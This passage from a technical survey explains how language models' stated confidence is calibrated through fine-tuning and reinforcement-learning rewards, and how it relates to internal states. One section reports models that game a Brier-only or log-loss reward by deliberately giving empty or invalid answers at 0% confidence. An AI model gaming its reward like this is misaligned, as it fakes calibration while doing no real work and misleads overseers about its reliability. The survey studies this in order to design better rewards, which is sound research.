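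Even the successful version gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Of the 494 answers given 5%, 22.3% were right, and of the 498 given 95%, 77.1% were right, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. The model could separate likely right answers from likely wrong ones, but both percentages were too extreme. The training targets probably explain this. About 85% of the questions had a target of 5% or 95%, and with an ordinary token loss, a model that gives both some probability still writes the more probable one. This success also needs replicating, because it comes from one training run of one small model, and the change behind it was chosen after the first result was known.

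It was reasonable to worry that training on wrong answers would teach a model to repeat them, and later work offers a way around this. *CalibSFT*, the method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), trains the reasoning and the answer only on correct responses but trains the confidence on all of them. The model can then learn when to state low confidence without learning the mistakes. *CalibSFT* also balances the confidence targets across the whole range. Chaudhry and colleagues had likewise limited the number of examples at each confidence level. Removing wrong answers made little difference in their experiments, perhaps because their targets came from P(True), which can be low even when an answer is correct.

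### What the training costs

Getting enough labels is no longer a large obstacle. ConfTuner used 2,000 graded answers and took four minutes to train on four GPUs. Li and colleagues compare this with SaySelf, an earlier method that builds its targets from agreement among replies and needed 100 replies to each of 90,000 questions. The remaining difficulty is finding questions that have a reliable answer key and also resemble what users ask.

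Fine-tuning a model requires access to its weights, or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. For other closed models, a second model can provide the confidence. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge GPT-4o's answers. Across the five question sets, Llama's confidence had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Asking GPT-4o for several guesses and averaging the results over repeated prompts gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.641, but the ECE was 0.150 and each question needed three calls to the larger model.

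Another advantage of a separate judge is that the answers stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues use the original model to write the answers and the LoRA version only to judge them, which adds a step for every answer. Training one model to do both jobs can make it less accurate. After training with ConfTuner, Llama's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA. In the successful version of the Gemma experiment, accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 percentage points.

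The most persistent problem is poor calibration on unfamiliar questions. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still describes transfer to new kinds of question as challenging. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA, its ECE improved from 0.128 to 0.075 on GSM8K but worsened from 0.041 to 0.231 on HotpotQA. Rescaling the confidence scores on a small graded sample can correct their calibration, but if the scores are also poor at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, the model needs new training examples.

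## Reinforcement learning that harms calibration and rewards that restore it

Reinforcement learning makes a model's own high-scoring answers more likely. Whether this helps or harms calibration depends largely on what the reward pays for.

### Why a reward for correctness favours guessing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually gives an answer 1 point if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Writing "I don't know" scores 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, so the reward always favors guessing. A lucky guess also scores as much as a correct answer reached by careful derivation. The reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a model isn't penalized for writing "100%" after every answer.

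The effect on token probabilities is more direct. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and as far as the model can tell, A has a 60% chance of being right and B has 40%. If the model writes A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest at q = 1. The best strategy is to write A every time, so A ends up with a token probability of 1 and a 60% chance of being right. Next-token training on texts that contain A 60% of the time would instead lead to q = 0.6, because the log loss is a proper scoring rule. After reinforcement learning, the token probability shows how often the model will give an answer, which can be very different from how likely the answer is to be correct.

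*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) attributes this sharpening to how the usual algorithms update the model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of the experiments below use, samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An answer with even a slight advantage gains probability at each update, and over many updates its probability can approach 1.

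RLHF sharpens a language model's probabilities. Tian and colleagues explain that it moves probability towards the answers people like most and away from the relative frequencies of the possible answers.

### Early evidence from preference training

The best-known early evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which charts GPT-4's token probabilities against its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, the stage that includes RLHF. Before post-training, the points lie close to the diagonal, where probability equals accuracy, and afterwards they are clearly off it.

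In the same year, Tian and colleagues compared the token probabilities of Llama-2-70B with those of its chat version and found that RLHF generally worsened both ECE and the area under the accuracy-coverage curve. Verbalised confidence recovered some of the loss, most clearly on TruthfulQA. Measuring the chat model's confidence by agreement among ten replies gave an ECE (with squared gaps) of 0.405 on that dataset, while asking for four guesses with probabilities gave a better but still poor 0.231.

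These comparisons don't isolate preference training, because post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) separates the two steps by comparing the original Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned on instructions, and a version that then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that the preference step caused the miscalibration, at least for Mistral-7B.

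### A reward that includes the stated confidence

If a reward for correctness ignores confidence, an obvious remedy is to put confidence into the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

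R = z − (q − z)².

The second term is the Brier score of that one answer. The table shows what different confidences earn.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

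p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average when the model states 80%, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09 when it states 30%, so the model still gets more reward for finding the better answer. Stating 100% for the 30% answer would earn −0.40 on average.

Damani and colleagues prove both properties as a theorem. The theorem describes the output with the highest expected reward, so it doesn't guarantee that training will find that output, or that the confidences will be right on new kinds of question. RLCR's formula also gives less reward than RLVR's for progress on hard questions. Under RLCR, raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.0075 to the expected reward, while raising it from 85% to 90% adds 0.0875. Under RLVR, either increase adds 0.05.

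### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The correctness term is needed to keep the model from being rewarded for deliberately wrong answers. With the Brier term alone, a model that accurately states its probability p of being correct gets an average reward of −p(1 − p). That is −0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, but 0, the highest possible reward, for an answer that is certainly wrong and given 0% confidence. The model could therefore get the maximum reward by writing wrong answers on purpose, which is much easier than finding right ones.

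Damani and colleagues took a model already trained with RLVR and trained it further on the Brier term alone. It began to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its accuracy fell to 0%, while its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0. When they applied the same reward only to the analysis and confidence, not to the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08. But AUROC was only 0.53, so the confidences were about right on average but almost useless for finding errors.

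Adding a correctness reward doesn't make every proper scoring rule safe. If log loss replaces the Brier term, an accurately stated confidence earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For a coin flip this is 0.5 − 0.693, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, which is better than the coin flip or any other honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. Tripling the reward for correctness lowers that threshold to about 13%, but no finite reward removes it, because log loss has no upper limit. The penalty in the Brier score never exceeds 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just large enough to remove it.

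Damani and colleagues built a small guessing game to see whether a model would exploit this. Each of five options has an unknown probability of being drawn. The model sees up to five past draws and predicts the next one, or gives the invalid answer −1 with 0% confidence. The model trained with the Brier term made real predictions and got 34.4% right, with an ECE of 0.02. The model trained with log loss answered −1 almost every time and got none right.

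The same log-loss reward caused no collapse on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, somewhat worse than with the Brier term. Whether a model learns to exploit a flaw in its reward seems to depend on the questions and perhaps on the model's size.

A simpler alternative is to reward the model for saying "I don't know". Damani and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 50%. When the model trained this way was later asked for its confidence, it had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.61 on HotpotQA. It had learned whether its chance of success was above 50%, which is much less informative than a probability.

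### What RLCR achieved on HotpotQA

In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They gave the model eight paragraphs with each question, including both, one or neither of the two needed for the answer, so it had good reason to be unsure on many questions. The HotpotQA test in the table always included both needed paragraphs. The columns for new tasks show averages over six other question sets, covering trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science.

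| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, new tasks | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR, verbalised confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, classifier trained with log loss | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
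| RLVR, classifier trained with Brier score | 63.0% | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| RLVR, probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After RLVR, the model gave nearly every answer a confidence between 90% and 100%. Its ECE of 0.37 matched its error rate, and its AUROC was no better than chance. The model trained with RLCR was almost as accurate, but its ECE was 0.03 and its confidences were spread over the whole range.

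On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 with RLVR because accuracy rose while confidence stayed high, so the table doesn't quite show that RLVR harmed calibration there. The harm is clearer on the new tasks, where accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

The answer probability, the average probability of the tokens in the answer, had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA, though its lead over RLCR was within the margin of error. Its ECE was 0.36 because the answer is usually determined during reasoning, so the tokens are nearly certain by the time the model writes it. Rescaling the probabilities using some graded answers could lower the ECE considerably without changing the ranking. But on the new tasks, the answer probability's AUROC fell to 0.60, while RLCR's stayed at 0.68.

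The two classifiers are separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B that read the RLVR model's reasoning and answer and predict whether the answer is right. They came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but did worse on new tasks, and they require training and running a second large model. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may transfer better because one model solves the problem and judges the solution, or because its confidence has to adjust as its accuracy improves during training. They didn't test these explanations separately.

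RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 on new tasks is still high, and results varied widely between tasks. On TriviaQA its ECE was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for RLVR. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, RLCR's ECE was worse than RLVR's, at 0.30 against 0.09. Both models got about 91% of the answers right, so RLVR's usual near-certainty was close to its accuracy, while RLCR was underconfident. RLCR's confidence still separated correct from incorrect answers far better, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50.

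On a SimpleQA question about who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, both models invented a wrong name. The RLVR model reported 100% confidence in its answer, while the RLCR model reported 25% after noting in its analysis that the name was not well known in the field.

### How much the written analysis helps

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues told the trained RLCR model to skip the analysis and asked the RLVR model to write one.

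| Model and output | Tokens per answer | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR with analysis | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR without analysis | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLVR with analysis | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLVR without analysis | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Most of RLCR's improvement in calibration came from the reward. Without the analysis, RLCR was still far better calibrated than RLVR and used less than half as many tokens as the full version.

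The analysis seems to contain useful information. Classifiers with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters predicted correctness better from RLCR's output, with the confidence removed, than from RLVR's output. A 7-billion-parameter classifier did about equally well with either, so a capable enough classifier can apparently detect the same signs of error from the solution itself.

### A warm-up that cost accuracy

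In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model's analyses were often generic, so they also tried a warm-up before RLCR. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, analyze the model's own solutions to 500 problems, then fine-tuned the model on the result.

| Method | Accuracy, maths | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, new tasks | AUROC | ECE |
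|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The warm-up gave the best confidences but lowered accuracy on new tasks by about seven percentage points. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to write arbitrary numbers when the question isn't about mathematics brought accuracy back to 49.8%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a formatting habit the model learned by training on numerical answers, though the instruction also raised ECE from 0.18 to 0.21.

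### When reasoning training improves confidence

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found that training for reasoning can improve verbalised confidence even when the training isn't designed for calibration. They compared related models at three stages of training. In the 32-billion-parameter series, the first model is Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary chat model. The second was trained on long reasoning texts generated by DeepSeek-R1, and the third, Skywork-32B, added reinforcement learning on mathematics.

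| Test | ECE: chat → reasoning texts → reinforcement learning | AUROC: same order |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.752 → 0.240 → 0.183 | 0.695 → 0.813 → 0.928 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.411 → 0.217 → 0.174 | 0.603 → 0.798 → 0.790 |
| SuperGPQA (questions from many graduate fields) | 0.446 → 0.352 → 0.298 | 0.644 → 0.659 → 0.665 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 0.472 → 0.152 → 0.074 | 0.556 → 0.777 → 0.876 |
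| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.623 → 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.615 → 0.611 → 0.615 |
| FreshQA (facts, some recent) | 0.438 → 0.483 → 0.442 | 0.732 → 0.769 → 0.789 |

Some of the fall in ECE comes from higher accuracy, which rose from 9.7% to 65.7% on AIME after training on reasoning texts. But higher accuracy can't explain the fall in the last step, reinforcement learning, which lowered AIME accuracy to 51.3%. The model must have stated lower confidence. The researchers ran AIME five times, but it has only 60 problems.

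The gains are on tasks where working through the problem can reveal a mistake. A failed check or a conflict between two results gives the model some evidence that its answer may be wrong. More reasoning seldom helps with an obscure fact the model never learned, and on the two factual tests ECE ended about where it started.

Reasoning training also nearly eliminated refusals on these factual tests. The 32-billion-parameter chat model declined to answer 2,492 times, the model trained on reasoning texts 76 times, and Skywork 63 times. Zeng and colleagues excluded unanswered questions from the ECE, so the chat model's score covers only the questions it answered. The much larger DeepSeek-R1, however, had an ECE of 0.324 on SimpleQA, lower than the 0.515 of the chat model DeepSeek-V3, so the harm to calibration may be worst in smaller models.

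Subject matter alone doesn't explain why these results differ from those of Damani and colleagues, whose RLVR model had an AUROC of 0.47 on mathematics. Earlier training may explain the difference. Their model wasn't trained on long reasoning texts before reinforcement learning, whereas Skywork had already been trained to write long solutions that recheck earlier steps, and it could base its confidence on them. The two studies also used different prompts and model sizes, so this explanation needs a direct test.

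### Confidence values that training rarely tries

The central argument of *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) is that even a reward with the right optimum can only teach a model about outputs it produces. Before reinforcement learning, three open models, including Qwen3-8B, gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%, and their confidence clustered at the same high values for wrong answers as for right ones. The paper calls this starting distribution the confidence prior.

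The paper proves that the push towards any confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. In symbols, if the model states value i with probability πᵢ, the value earns an expected reward uᵢ, and the average over all values is J, then the push is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 samples and 30% in the other one. Under the Brier term, the average reward is −0.63 for stating 95% and −0.21 for stating 30%. The push towards 30% is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.106, roughly 25 times as strong. If training samples 32 answers per question, nearly three quarters of the groups will have no answer stating 30% to learn from.

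RLCR training of Qwen3-8B fitted this account. ECE fell during training but AUROC didn't rise, because the model mostly shifted its stated confidence among a few common values. Between one mathematics test and a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1% but mean confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the model with *CalibSFT* before reinforcement learning, so that it already uses the whole scale. *CalibSFT* samples 50 answers to each question and sets each answer's target to the average of its own grade and the share of the 50 that are correct. If 30 of the 50 are correct, the target is 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. These targets still average 0.6, the model's success rate. The table gives averages over eight mathematics tests and eight tests of other kinds.

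| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, maths | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, other tests | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| *CalibSFT* only | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| *CalibSFT*, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

The supervised stage alone lowered AUROC on unfamiliar tests, but reinforcement learning then raised it above its original level. Starting from *CalibSFT* also improved average ECE and AUROC on both groups of tests for the four other confidence rewards the paper tested.

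Suitable training questions may reduce the clustering. The RLCR model of Damani and colleagues used the full range of confidence on HotpotQA without this preparation, perhaps because so many of its training questions lacked the necessary evidence that low confidence often earned a higher reward.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A single confidence stated after the answer has to reflect both how hard the question is and whether this particular solution worked. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model state one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it answers. The first is a verbalised counterpart of P(IK), and its target is the share of sampled answers to the question that are correct. The second is a counterpart of P(True), and its target is the grade of this one answer.

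The researchers, from the AI company Cohere, trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They also trained simplified versions of earlier methods on the same data. In the table, *CoCA* outputs its confidence only before reasoning. *DCPO* outputs it only afterwards and is trained toward a target halfway between the two described above. *CALIBER*'s scores are for its second confidence.

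| Method | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B | Accuracy, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| *CoCA*, simplified | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| *DCPO*, simplified | 0.059 | 0.780 | 78.9% | 0.027 | 0.811 | 81.7% |
| *CALIBER* | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

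*CALIBER* was clearly better for the smaller model, but RLCR was nearly as good for the larger one. *CoCA*'s 30-billion-parameter model is another case of low ECE without discrimination, because its confidence hardly varied between questions. The researchers chose which training checkpoint to report by its ECE and AUROC on this same test, so all these scores may slightly overstate performance.

The results on other subjects don't have that problem. On TriviaQA, *CALIBER*'s ECE was 0.082 for the smaller model and 0.111 for the larger one, compared with 0.161 and 0.144 for RLCR. On SimpleQA, where every method got only about 5% right, the smaller model's ECE was 0.546 with RLCR and 0.296 with *CALIBER*. Even with *CALIBER*, the model was still badly overconfident.

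To test whether the pairing of targets matters, Finlay and colleagues swapped them, training the first confidence on the individual grade and the second on the group's success rate. On the mathematics test, the swapped version of the smaller model had a slightly lower ECE, 0.024 against 0.028. But on all three tests of other subjects, the original pairing had the lower ECE for both model sizes.

In early attempts to train the first confidence, it collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. All the answers to a question share the same target, so when the model keeps stating similar values, the rewards are also similar and GRPO has little to compare. Training therefore began with the first confidence alone, for 400 of the 500 steps in the smaller model and 100 in the larger. Like the September paper's results, this suggests that a model needs some variety in its confidence before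 a calibration reward can have much effect.

### Adding confidence in the reasoning

A correct answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, therefore have the model state a confidence r in its reasoning as well as a confidence a in its answer. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

- if the answer is correct, λ₁(a − r)²;
- if the answer is wrong, λ₂r².

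The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control the size of each penalty. When the answer is correct, the model loses points if its two confidences differ. When the answer is wrong, it also loses points for being confident in its reasoning.

Combining the two penalties changes which answer confidence earns the highest expected reward. If the answer has a 50% chance of being right, the best value of a is 0.5 with either penalty alone. With both weights at 1, the best values are a = 0.4 and r = 0.2, so the combined reward favours some underconfidence. This could help on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident, but it removes RLCR's guarantee that stating the true probability earns the highest expected reward.

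On subjects outside the mathematics training data, *RL-ARC* lowered ECE from RLCR's 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.28 to 0.19 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69 for Qwen3-8B but stayed at 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.64 for Llama. Accuracy was 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points higher than with RLCR. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, the penalty for wrong answers accounted for the whole fall in ECE. With only the penalty for correct answers, ECE was 0.21, no better than RLCR's.

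### Repair after reinforcement learning

Developers can also keep the reward unchanged and correct the model's confidence afterwards. Xie and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, already trained with reinforcement learning, and trained it further in three ways on the same data: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. They measured token probabilities, not verbalised confidence. On four classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. On mathematics and trivia, it was the probability of "Yes" when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct, a form of P(True).

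| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Supervised fine-tuning substantially improved both ECE and AUROC. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the averages support this only for DPO's AUROC. GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged and slightly lowered ECE, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. The original model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that more of it didn't make the model's confidence reliable again, but not how much the earlier training had harmed it.

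Supervised fine-tuning on the worked solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered the model's accuracy on those school mathematics problems from 92.5% to 83.1%. Fine-tuning on correct solutions that the model had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6%. But the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the results don't show whether the repair works on other tasks.

Xie and colleagues also tested the repaired confidence in a system that looks up supporting text only when confidence in a trivia answer falls below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. After the repair, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a 70% threshold, the system searched for 58% of the questions and gained 18.75 percentage points of accuracy, compared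 with 19.75 points from searching every time.

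## Studies that compare stated confidence with the model's internal states

Some studies compare a model's stated confidence with an estimate of its internal confidence, rather than checking its answers against an answer key. Faithfulness is how closely the two match. Stated confidence can be faithful but badly calibrated. For example, if a model gives the same wrong birth year in twenty out of twenty replies and never hedges, its wording matches the consistency of its answers even though the year is wrong.

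### How researchers estimate and change internal confidence

The internal estimate can come from repeated sampling, token probability or a probe. To train a probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers and record its activations at one layer and one position in the text, such as the last token before the answer. Each record is a vector h of several thousand numbers. They then fit a weight vector w and a number b so that

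p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

comes close to 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations. Moving h along w raises the probe's estimate, and moving it at right angles to w leaves the estimate unchanged.

A probe only finds a correlation. To test cause and effect, researchers change the activations while the model runs. In steering, they take the average activations from cases with high stated confidence and subtract the average from cases with low stated confidence. They then add the resulting vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the model's activations:

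h′ = h + αv.

If the stated confidence rises when α is positive and falls when α is negative, activity along v influences the stated number. Patching is a related method in which researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another.

### Comparisons with sampling and token probability

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured whether a model hedges when its answers vary. They divide a reply into assertions. The decisiveness of an assertion A, written dec(A), is the probability that a reader would give it after seeing only the reply. The model's intrinsic confidence, conf(A), is the share of 20 further sampled answers that don't contradict it. For a reply with n assertions,

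faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|.

Suppose a model writes that Barack Obama is an American politician and adds, "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure." If the first assertion has decisiveness and confidence of 1, and the second has decisiveness of 0.6 and confidence of 0.9, the average gap between decisiveness and confidence is 0.15, so faithfulness is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. The score drops whether the model hedges too much, as it does here, or too little.

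Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models and two GPT models on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, and on Natural Questions, whose questions come from real users. They averaged faithfulness within ten bins of intrinsic confidence and gave each bin equal weight, so that a model couldn't score well by having high confidence in most answers. A model that never hedges scores 0.5. The table shows the two strongest models.

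| Prompt | Gemini Ultra, PopQA | GPT-4 Turbo, PopQA | Gemini Ultra, Natural Questions | GPT-4 Turbo, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Instruction to hedge when uncertain | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| The same instruction with examples | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

When asked the plain question, none of the five models hedged, even when their sampled answers disagreed. The instruction produced some hedges, but they were only weakly related to intrinsic confidence. The 0.70 is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that gave every assertion a decisiveness of 0.5 would score 0.75 by the same formula without tracking its confidence.

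These results describe models from 2023 and early 2024 that had no special training for this task. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues later fine-tuned models on the models' own answers, adding hedges that reflect how much those answers vary (*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, 2025).

Stated numbers still match internal confidence only weakly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open models for a confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks and compared it with the token probability of the chosen option. The average correlation across individual questions was 0.135. It was 0.483 when they compared average confidences for combinations of task, model and prompt, so agreement between averages is weak evidence of agreement on single answers.

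Stated confidence and token probabilities can be close even when their correlation is low. If a model states about 95% for every answer and its token probabilities are all near 0.99, the two differ little but have almost no variation to correlate. Zhang and colleagues found values bunched together like this in models trained to follow instructions. The ECE of those models' stated confidence was also worse than that of the original models, 0.287 against 0.191.

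### When the model computes its confidence

A model could work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or it could do so while answering and store the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests these two possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B. It examines the model's activations at the line break directly after the answer. These activations can't depend on the request for a confidence rating, because the request comes later and the model processes text from left to right.

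Steering at this line break changed the stated confidence, with the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the confidence also changed it, but only in later layers, 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect. The researchers also copied activations at the line break from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one, which lowered the stated confidence. Copying them between two high-confidence questions did not lower it.

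They then blocked attention between particular tokens. Blocking the final colon's direct attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the stated numbers, no more than in a control test. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21%. These results support the idea that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the stated number. The effect was partial and disappeared with a longer prompt, probably because the information could also travel through other tokens.

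The stored signal contains more information than token probability alone. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probability together explained 10%. Even with this extra information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

### Whether stated confidence depends on the answer

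*ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2025) presents evidence that models don't compute their stated confidence from the answer. The researchers gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B different answers to the same question and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each possible confidence level. For most pairs of answers, these probabilities were almost the same. Some of this similarity is reasonable, since two equally implausible answers deserve the same confidence. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, in which Llama and Mistral models still stated high confidence after the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens.

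The two findings are partly compatible. A token's activations depend on all the text before it, so the answer tokens also carry information about the question. A model could base its stated confidence on those tokens and still give nearly the same number for any answer to that question. But Kumaran and colleagues also replaced the answer's tokens with average activations, and Gemma 3's confidence fell to the lowest level. The two studies used different models and different replacements, so only running both tests on the same model could settle the conflict.

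ADVICE fine-tunes a model to pay more attention to its answer. Seo and colleagues took trivia questions that the model got right and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. Let μ₁ be the model's average confidence in the correct answer and μ₂ its average confidence in the wrong one. Besides a term that preserves the model's ability to answer, the loss has three parts:

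- max(0, 0.6 − D), where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of confidence probabilities;
- max(0, 1 − (μ₁ − μ₂));
- |1 − (μ₁ + μ₂)|.

The first part separates the two sets of probabilities, the second makes the correct answer's confidence the higher one, and the third makes the two averages add up to 1. The third part isn't always appropriate, because a model that can't choose between four plausible answers should give each one 25%, and two of them would then add up to only 50%.

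The table shows scores before and after training. Only TriviaQA resembles the training questions. LogiQA tests logical reasoning.

| Model and measure | TriviaQA | MMLU | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ECE | 0.219 → 0.062 | 0.210 → 0.056 | 0.391 → 0.119 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ECE | 0.169 → 0.104 | 0.269 → 0.086 | 0.538 → 0.230 |
| Mistral 7B, ECE | 0.328 → 0.145 | 0.353 → 0.287 | 0.518 → 0.356 |
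| Gemma 2 9B, AUROC | 0.527 → 0.774 | 0.501 → 0.659 | 0.509 → 0.578 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC | 0.562 → 0.770 | 0.508 → 0.692 | 0.505 → 0.579 |
| Mistral 7B, AUROC | 0.516 → 0.747 | 0.515 → 0.627 | 0.521 → 0.593 |

After training, stated confidence dropped when padding replaced the answer, so the models had become more sensitive to the answer. Seo and colleagues conclude that neglect of the answer is a primary cause of overconfidence. Their own comparison makes this less certain, because ConfTuner, which has no special term for sensitivity to the answer, gave Gemma and Mistral a higher AUROC than ADVICE on all three question sets.

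### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

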